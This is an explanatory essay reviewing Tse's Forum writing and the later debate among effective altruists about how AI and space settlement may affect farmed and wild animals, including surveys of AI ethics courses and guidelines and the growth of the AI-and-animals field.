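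Tse also cited an April Fools' joke, which he had taken as real, about a joint venture between SpaceX and the physics laboratory CERN to build fish farms on Mars by 2029. He corrected the post, adding that the joke's author seemed to think the idea feasible.

The other projects are real, but they concern early settlements with few people and little room, so they are weak evidence of what a civilisation would eat after it had filled the solar system. They would matter more if early choices were hard to undo, as the commenter Saulius suggested. A colony that becomes good at farming animals may find it harder to switch later, so advocates could try to keep animals out of the plans now. Tse agreed, but in the post he recommended only more research. In a separate proposal, he suggested studying whether cultivated meat or space settlement would come first, and watching whether AI makes farms without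 workers possible. He thought farming in space would probably end eventually, but that even a 0.1% chance of it continuing would matter at this scale.

A commenter raised another objection by quoting to Tse from *Which is better for animal welfare*, a Forum thread on settling planets. In that thread, Carl Shulman pointed out that the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so animals on planets would make almost no difference to the totals of a civilisation that used most of that energy. This weakens examples such as fish farms on Mars. It doesn't directly reduce Tse's totals, because Newberry's population figures already assume that most people live in artificial habitats away from planets. But that assumption means Tse needs a reason to expect farms in those habitats, where every animal would take up space that someone had to build.

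### Digital minds

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether Tse still expected so many farmed animals if digital people came to fill most of the universe. Digital people would run on computers and have little reason to farm anything.

Tse conceded that his upper estimates would then shrink a lot, and he added a note to the post saying that his numbers depend heavily on how likely such a future is. The totals for Earth might roughly hold if biological humans stayed there. The one reason he could think of for digital beings to keep animals was to extract resources from planets by having the animals eat and decompose things. A commenter found this unlikely because mining is mechanical.

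Shah cared mainly about the ratio of digital people to animals, because it affects which group to help. In Newberry's largest scenario, the universe could support around 10⁵⁴ digital lives, about three million times Tse's number of farmed invertebrates.

In the post, Tse had already called this the strongest argument against his position, and replied that it would make biological humans unimportant too. That is a fair reply to a longtermist who dismisses animals but cares about future biological humans. It doesn't work against someone who accepts that biological humans would be unimportant, as one commenter thought most longtermists would. The commenter added that humanity would still matter as the creator of digital minds, a role farmed animals would not have.

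Tse was also unsure whether digital minds could be conscious. Shah was fairly confident that they could. If a program copied every equation governing a person's brain and received the same signals from the senses, it would behave exactly as that person does, including saying it was conscious. Shah thought it very likely would be. But the example shows only that the behaviour would match, and the dispute is about whether the program would have experiences. Still, Tse's uncertainty doesn't change the result of the comparison, because even a 1% chance that digital minds can feel would leave them far more numerous in expectation, if they are likely to spread at all.

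### Would richer people treat farmed animals better?

A commenter argued that as food takes up a smaller share of the world's income, better conditions for farmed animals will become cheap. Tse called this a very good point that he hadn't considered, but he doubted that people would pay. Eggs cost about 0.1% of the world's income, and he estimated that cage-free eggs would add 20% to 40% to that cost. Yet two decades of campaigning had not ended cages, and China was caging more hens as it grew richer. In 2026 he wrote that 93% of China's white-feathered broilers (chickens raised for meat) now also live in cages. This is good evidence that wealth alone isn't enough, though two decades is very short compared with the timescales his post considers.

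Another reader, Dony, hoped that scarcity would force people in space to look after their animals. Tse answered that raising tilapia as efficiently as possible is a different aim from giving them good lives, and that farms on Earth became factory farms by pursuing efficiency.

### The lock-in post

Tse saw a problem even if substitutes did end factory farming. In *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming with alternative protein?* (2022), which he wrote in five hours without research, he argued that humanity probably has only one chance to end the farming of animals for food on moral grounds. Alternative proteins are plant-based foods and meat grown from cells, meant to replace animal products. If they become cheaper and tastier than those products, people could still ban factory farms afterwards, but they would have lost the chance to give something up for the animals' sake.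 Tse called this a lock-in, an outcome that is very hard or impossible to reverse.

He feared that people would then feel they had made moral progress when they had only found a better product. Cars replaced working horses in this way, and people still use horses for sport, tourism and gambling. Advocates might relax after winning on food, while some smaller use of animals grew. He imagined a billion insects being farmed for semiconductors in 2030, too few for anyone to bother banning the practice, and far more being farmed later. People facing a new moral catastrophe in 2100, perhaps the mistreatment of digital beings, would also have less cause to hope that humanity could change for moral reasons. He was somewhat encouraged by the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that campaigners, more than economics, had ended slavery.

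Tse thought it extremely valuable to take this moral step before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. He wrote that this was possibly more important than anything else in the post, because humanity had never made a large-scale shift away from using animals except for self-interested reasons. He even raised the possibility of campaigning against alternative proteins, though he found this hard to say. He didn't explain how the moral step would affect such an AI. He mentioned in passing that AI might learn from how humans treat animals, which would provide a link, but it would then also learn from everything else people do.

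### The objections and Tse's change of mind

Tobias Baumann distinguished the end of factory farming from a lasting change in attitudes towards animals. He thought the second was arguably more important in the long term, but asked why it couldn't come later. People who no longer ate animals might find it easier to accept that animals have rights, because the idea would no longer condemn their own diet. Tse replied that attitudes could still change, but that the change might be less likely and less deep. He insisted only that the chance to end farming for moral reasons would be gone. That is true by definition, but he relied on intuition on whether losing that chance would do lasting harm.

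Tejas Subramaniam took Baumann's point further, arguing that many people's moral views about animals rationalise eating them, so advocates might do much better once substitutes had replaced, say, 80% of meat. They could campaign then, before any ban. Moral appeals without a substitute would have to overcome generations of custom, and might fail. Subramaniam also thought it unjust to let animals go on suffering so that humanity could learn a lesson, much as it would be wrong to allow crimes on the grounds that fear of the police doesn't teach criminals that crime is wrong.

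Mauricio, another commenter, objected that one could just as easily tell the opposite story, in which later advocates learn from an economic victory to be practical. Tse answered that advocates already told that story at their retreats, so his own deserved consideration too. Mauricio agreed that the two speculations roughly cancelled out, but thought history and psychology better supported a third claim, that good values are more likely to last when they are convenient. He also thought people understated the economic and military motives for abolishing slavery.

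Subramaniam's argument changed Tse's mind. He added to the post that advocates should speed up alternative proteins after all, then put much more effort into moral and legal campaigns once these had replaced roughly 70 to 80% of factory farming. He thought horse advocates never had this opportunity because cars replaced horses too quickly.

The new plan is much better than the old one because it doesn't make animals wait. But the threshold comes from an example in Subramaniam's comment, and it is unclear what it measures. By the figures in Tse's far-future post, land animals are less than 6% of the farmed animals slaughtered each year. A campaign timed by the amount of meat replaced might therefore begin when substitutes had replaced all beef, pork and chicken but more than nine-tenths of the animals were still being farmed.

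A late ban could also be hard to enforce. One reader thought inspectors could not tell cultivated meat from slaughtered meat, so small slaughterhouses would survive. Another replied that the two would probably differ chemically, and that governments could inspect producers instead of checking what people eat.

### Tse's views in 2026

In Forum comments from 2026, Tse considered what would have contributed most to ending factory farming for food if it ended before 2100. He supposed that cultivated meat would have replaced at least 70% of it, but leaned towards social and moral change as the main cause. He put the chance of cultivated meat replacing everything at close to zero, because people eat many kinds of fish and crustaceans, often want them fresh or whole, and will sometimes pay extra for "the real thing". He thought even a small market for farmed fish would keep factory farming going,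 because fish farms are factory farms at any size. But he saw a real chance that moral change could end factory farming without any commercially successful cultivated meat.

His reasons suggest that technology needs moral change to end factory farming completely, but not that moral change would contribute more than technology. If cultivated meat removed 70% of factory farming and made the remaining 30% easier to oppose, most people would credit it more than moral change. PabloAMC expected cultivated meat to work in roughly this way, by making factory farming harder to justify, and the Sentience Institute, a research group, observes that many actions are both social and technological.

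These comments fit the plan Tse reached in 2022, which was to use substitutes first and moral campaigns for whatever factory farming remained. They also leave little of his original fear, because if cultivated meat can't replace all factory farming for food, there is still a chance to end the rest for moral reasons. He still worried about factory farming for other uses, and had added remote-controlled animal cyborgs to the list. But a commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* noted that many effective altruists outside animal welfare were far more confident that advanced AI would end factory farming.

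## Was the subject neglected, and have effective altruists taken it up?

In 2022 Tse told Forum readers that both AI researchers and animal advocates were overlooking what AI would do to animals. His best evidence was a survey he and Singer did for their paper, but it mostly covers AI ethics, so it is weak evidence about effective altruists.

### The survey

Singer and Tse collected courses from an open spreadsheet of technology ethics syllabuses, then searched Google and Baidu for more in English and Chinese. They kept courses that touched on AI and had lecture slides or a class-by-class syllabus online. Of the 71 that remained, one mentioned AI's possible role in wildlife preservation, and none discussed the welfare of individual animals.

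They also reviewed hundreds of papers on AI ethics, alignment and governance, and found four about AI's effects on animals in general. Finally, they reviewed 68 statements of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations. The vast majority appealed to ideas such as "benefits to humanity", and about a fifth put humans at the centre or implied that only humans matter.

Newer figures appear in the slides for a 2023 talk by Singer and Tse, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*.

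| Material | 2022 paper | 2023 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 71, of which one touched on wildlife | 77, none discussing animals |
| Papers (the slides add books) | "Hundreds", of which four discussed animals | More than 200, of which seven did |
| Statements of principle | 68, of which two mentioned "sentient beings" | 72, of which one discussed animals (Serbia's) |

The samples grew, but the wildlife course and the two statements about sentient beings dropped out of the results. Singer and Tse were probably stricter the second time and counted only statements that name animals. Serbia's guidelines, from March 2023, name them. But so do the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which ask developers to consider risks "to the environment or to animals", as Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) point out in *AI Ethics Guidelines*. Singer and Tse either left those guidelines out of their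 sample or thought the mention too slight to count.

The paper explains how the courses were chosen but not how the papers or statements were. The Chinese search found no course with readable materials, which leaves a gap in the course sample, even though several of the farm systems in the paper come from China and Taiwan.

The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a separate survey by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum that still supports the general result. They found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI principles, 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, and 38 of 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. "Nonhumans" here includes ecosystems and AI systems themselves, so animals must have come up even less often. The handbook's six exceptions were all about the moral status of AI.

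In early 2022, Hagendorff and colleagues knew of only five papers arguing that AI ethics should take animals into account, including Singer and Tse's own. Without that one, their count matches the four in Singer and Tse's paper, but Tse worked on both papers, so the match isn't an independent check. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 Forum post, credits Owe and Baum with surveying 77 courses, more than 200 papers and 73 statements. This is probably a mistake, since those are almost exactly the figures in Singer and Tse's slides, but a reader could easily think that a second survey had confirmed the first.

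The survey is good evidence that a student of AI ethics in 2022 would hardly ever have come across the subject of animals. It can't show that leaving them out was a mistake, since courses leave out many subjects, and effective altruists think neglect matters only where a problem is also large and tractable. People outside AI ethics were already working on animals and computers. Singer and Tse mention animal-computer interaction, a field that studies how animals use technology, and the many papers on using AI to raise farmed animals.

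Most AI guidelines still leave animals out. Coghlan and colleagues found no reference to animals in the G20's principles, and they write that Microsoft's and Google's principles typically omit them too. Academic work has changed more. In *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) writes that a growing number of animal ethicists raise the subject, but that people who build and use farm technology still discuss ethics in terms of privacy and fairness for humans.

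### What Tse proposed

In a 2022 comment on very large projects for animals, Tse, posting as Fai, suggested a charity called "AI For Animals". It would use AI to monitor welfare on farms, in transport and in shops, without relying on the industry's definition of welfare. It would also run a shared research hub for alternative proteins, because many start-ups were each hiring one or two data scientists and duplicating work. He considered decoding animal communication a long shot, but thought that translating a fish's complaint or plea might help advocates.

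His most unusual idea was to use drones to find wild animals that were certain to die, such as a deer that had fallen off a cliff or animals in the path of a forest fire, and kill them painlessly. He argued that this would hardly affect the ecosystem, since the animals would have died anyway. The plan therefore depends on correctly identifying animals that can't recover, which is hard to judge from the air.

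In the same comment, Tse made a proposal unrelated to AI that was much more concrete than anything on his AI list, where no item had a price or a first step. He wanted to pay Chinese manufacturers to fit electric stunners to machines that slaughter small fish, and guessed that $100 a machine would persuade most of them. One could test that guess with a few phone calls and count the fish affected.

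Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, rejected Tse's proposal on AI, animals and longtermism. He agreed with the decision because he thought the ideas were too immature and under-researched for a new charity.

Tse also proposed two research projects on space governance. One was about preventing factory farming from spreading beyond Earth. The other was about wild animals, which people might bring to other planets, deliberately or by accident, when making those planets habitable. He wanted researchers to ask whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, whether that would also be true on other planets, and whether robots could monitor animals where humans couldn't live. He included research on how to discuss the subject, since it tends to cause outrage.

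Tse questioned longtermists' vocabulary. Commenting on an essay about humanity's long-term trajectory, he asked why the trajectory shouldn't be that of all sentient beings, since the writer seemed to care about all of them. In another comment he called "humanity" and "future people" particularly biased terms, and guessed that longtermists used them mainly for strategic reasons. If so, the wording might do little harm among philosophers, but it could matter more to an engineer who takes "benefit humanity" as a specification.

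Tse also suspected that funders examined animal welfare groups more strictly than AI safety groups, looking harder at their track records, staff experience and work culture. He added that some donors resisted attempts to raise the very low salaries at animal charities. At least five people in animal welfare had told him that they thought groups outside longtermism were treated unfairly. His suspicion was only an impression formed from the animal welfare side, and he gave no figures for grants or rejections. He acknowledged that AI safety researchers give up much higher salaries elsewhere, and that some animal charities choose to pay badly.

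### Others with the same worry

Tse was not alone, even in 2022. When he mentioned his rejected proposal, he was replying to James Ozden, who had just discussed similar dangers with three other people at Charity Entrepreneurship's office. They feared that a very powerful AI would share most people's indifference to animals and fix it in place for centuries. (Only one of the four worked for the charity.)

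In *Steering AI to care for animals, and soon*, Andrew Critch gave a different explanation for the neglect. He thought too few people both cared about animal welfare and believed AI would determine most of what happens on Earth. Without such people, nobody would take the opportunities to steer AI towards helping animals. The only concrete project he knew of was Project CETI, which uses machine learning to study the calls of sperm whales, and he wanted far more support for such work within three to five years. One commenter doubted that whales were the right place to start. The commenter estimated that more than 99.99% of the beings whose interests matter would be hard to communicate with, and thought charismatic animals already get too much attention.

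The Sentience Institute replied that this was exactly the sort of work it did. It had worked mostly on farmed animals from 2016 to 2020 and mostly on AI since then, aiming to widen the range of beings people care about. But it had no project exclusively on how AI would affect biological animals. It put digital minds first because it expected them to be far more numerous in the long run. It also said it turned away dozens of highly qualified applicants in every hiring round for lack of money.

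This complicates the claim of neglect, because at least one group had thought about AI and animals for years and deliberately prioritized something else. Its reason for doing so is also the strongest objection to Tse's far-future estimates, so he couldn't answer that objection just by pointing out that few people worked on the subject.

### Growth since 2022

The subject began to attract organised interest in 2023. Princeton held a conference on AI, conscious machines and animals that October. AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, started late that year, and its largest conference in 2025 drew more than 300 people. More than 300 people have completed the FutureKind fellowship, a training programme on AI and animals.

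Demand was still growing in 2026. Sentient Futures accepted about 100 of 300 applicants for its autumn course, then about 200 of 300 for its spring course. It also ran an eight-week programme in which about 40 groups worked on projects, and was preparing its sixth conference.

Max Taylor, an animal advocate, wrote two of the posts that introduced the subject to Forum readers. The first, in 2023, listed ways AI might harm or help animals. For example, AI could let people with no knowledge of insects run insect farms, but it could also search slaughterhouse footage for abuse, or recognise animals by their natural features so that farmers needn't brand them. In the second, in 2025, he changed his aim, which had been to help end factory farming by 2100. He argued that if there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within five to ten years, advocates should try to align advanced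 AI and the people controlling it with animals' interests by 2030, while continuing some work that would pay off if AI came later.

Much less work is going on than the attendance figures might suggest. According to an estimate in a research agenda on animals and transformative AI (AI that radically changes society), begun in summer 2025, at most a dozen people spend any of their full-time work on reducing the harm such AI might do to animals. A few dozen more contribute occasionally. Most of the dozen are building the field, for instance by running courses and conferences, rather than trying to change AI systems or laws.

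Funders have also given money, though not always for the problems Tse stressed. The Earth Species Project, which tries to decode animal communication, received a $17 million grant. In 2026 the EA Animal Welfare Fund told advocates to prepare for more funding for animal advocacy in general.

*I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* maps about 80 organisations by their influence over AI and their concern for animals. The leading AI companies score high on influence but low on concern, where Anthropic gets 4 out of 10 and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta get 2. Animal groups have few direct links to these companies or to the main AI safety organisations. An AI tool assigned most of the scores and some were adjusted by hand, so the exact numbers mean little, but the overall picture is plausible. Effective altruists have taken up the subject mainly in animal advocacy, and much less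 in AI safety.

### How much of this came from Tse?

His influence is easiest to trace in academic work. Coghlan and Parker, in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), name Singer and Tse among the ethicists who had "recently begun to correct this oversight". *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) repeats the survey's figures as evidence that people in AI ethics ignore speciesism. Open Philanthropy paid to make the second paper free to read, a small but definite sign of support from effective altruists.

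Tse also influenced some of the Forum posts directly. Taylor thanked him for feedback on both of his posts and credited him with the idea of drones that treat or euthanise wild animals. The research agenda cites Tse's far-future post, though partly to criticise it for not dealing properly with digital minds. At least nine later Forum posts link to Critch's post.

The evidence shows only that Tse came before the organisations, not that he influenced them. His imagined charity had the same name as the group that started in 2023, but "AI for animals" is an obvious name, and there is no sign that the group's founders got it from him. Interest in AI also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a group like this would probably have appeared anyway.

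### The 2026 debate

From 23 to 29 March 2026, Forum users debated the statement "If AGI [artificial general intelligence] goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The vote appears on EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), and many voters gave their reasons in Tremlett's thread *AGI & Animals* (2026). One commenter read the result as a slight majority against the statement, with wide uncertainty, which is much weaker than the "emerging consensus" against it that *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* describes.

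Those who agreed mostly argued on economic grounds that in a very rich world, alternatives to animal products would become cheap and factory farming would lose its advantage. A few also thought that a truly superintelligent system would recognise that animals' suffering matters. Opponents answered that technology and growth have been bad for animals so far, most obviously through factory farming. They also feared that AI aligned with present human values would lock in indifference to animals, or that people would spread wild animal suffering to other planets. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative put the chance of a good outcome for animals at only about 30%, even if things went well for humans.

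Cheap substitutes might not replace farmed meat. In a separate Forum post, one writer gave cultivated meat an 80% chance of being developed if transformative AI arrives, and then a 40% chance of becoming most of the meat people eat, for a combined 32%. The writer reasoned that the same technology would make farmed meat cheap too. If a year's supply cost a rich person $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, price would no longer matter and people would eat whichever they preferred. This is a good reply to the economic argument, but it assumes that biological humans are still around and in charge. An AI safety worker answered that most colleagues expected neither. A company mining Venus, for example, would send robots, which don't eat meat.

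So the two sides were often picturing different futures. They also read the statement differently. Peter Wildeford, for example, was pessimistic that the methods that make AI safe for humans would also protect animals, but he was somewhat more hopeful that a world in which humans had done well would be one in which animals had too. Jim Buhler voted for complete disagreement because he thought nobody had good reason to believe the statement. He didn't expect things to go badly for animals. The total includes votes like his, so it can't serve as a forecast.

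Aidan Kankyoku thought the statement had about a 70% chance of being true but still wanted work specifically on animals. He argued that people in AI safety would never accept a 30% chance of disaster for humans. That is a fair point about the stakes, but it doesn't show that extra work would reduce the risk. Michael Dickens tried to model the options and found work on aligning AI with animals only marginally more cost-effective than general alignment work.

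### Is there anything useful to do?

Siobhan, who had worked for animal advocacy organisations for several years, made the objection most directly in another Forum post. She argued that AI systems carry out human preferences and most people want cheap meat, so any concern for animals that advocates add will be overridden as soon as it conflicts with profit. She asked for a concrete example of a named company's plan that advocates could change so that a specific number of animals would suffer less. She saw a clearer case for using AI to make cultivated meat cheaper, since it can search through combinations of nutrients and growth conditions much faster than a laboratory can.

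Constance Li, the director of Sentient Futures, pointed to the European Union's AI rules. Advocates had only a short time to get non-human welfare into the 2025 code of practice, and Coghlan and colleagues confirm that the code mentions it because of representations about animals. The mention is a success, but the code is voluntary and gives non-human welfare only as an example of a risk. When Siobhan asked for other cases, Li had "nothing as concrete". Li mentioned safety rules for self-driving cars, an idea that other effective altruists seemed to dislike, and defended building the field first. Siobhan found it hard to reconcile this slow preparation with the claim that the matter was urgent.

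Kankyoku also thought at first that the line about animals in Anthropic's constitution might explain Claude's better results, but after further research he gave more credit to Anthropic's general approach of teaching values. If he is right, asking other companies to copy the line may achieve little.

Lobbying the companies could even backfire. Beth Barnes, whose group tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned Kankyoku that every interest group might start pressing AI companies to train models on its beliefs, and that animal advocates would probably lose that contest. The research agenda's author has a more general worry, that the field will go on funding courses and conferences without finding anything for their graduates to do, and concludes that the field isn't a priority given what is known now.

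Tse and his co-authors have since proposed a modest standard that companies could adopt. "AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals" (2025) argues that AI systems should at least avoid causing unnecessary harm to animals when the cost of avoiding it is low. Coghlan and Parker objected that this is too little for systems used in farming, conservation and animal research. In a 2026 reply, Tse and his colleagues agreed that the standard should vary with how a system is used, and explained that they had kept it basic for practical reasons. A chatbot could meet the basic standard quite easily, but the standard would change much less on a factory farm, because giving chickens more room costs money.
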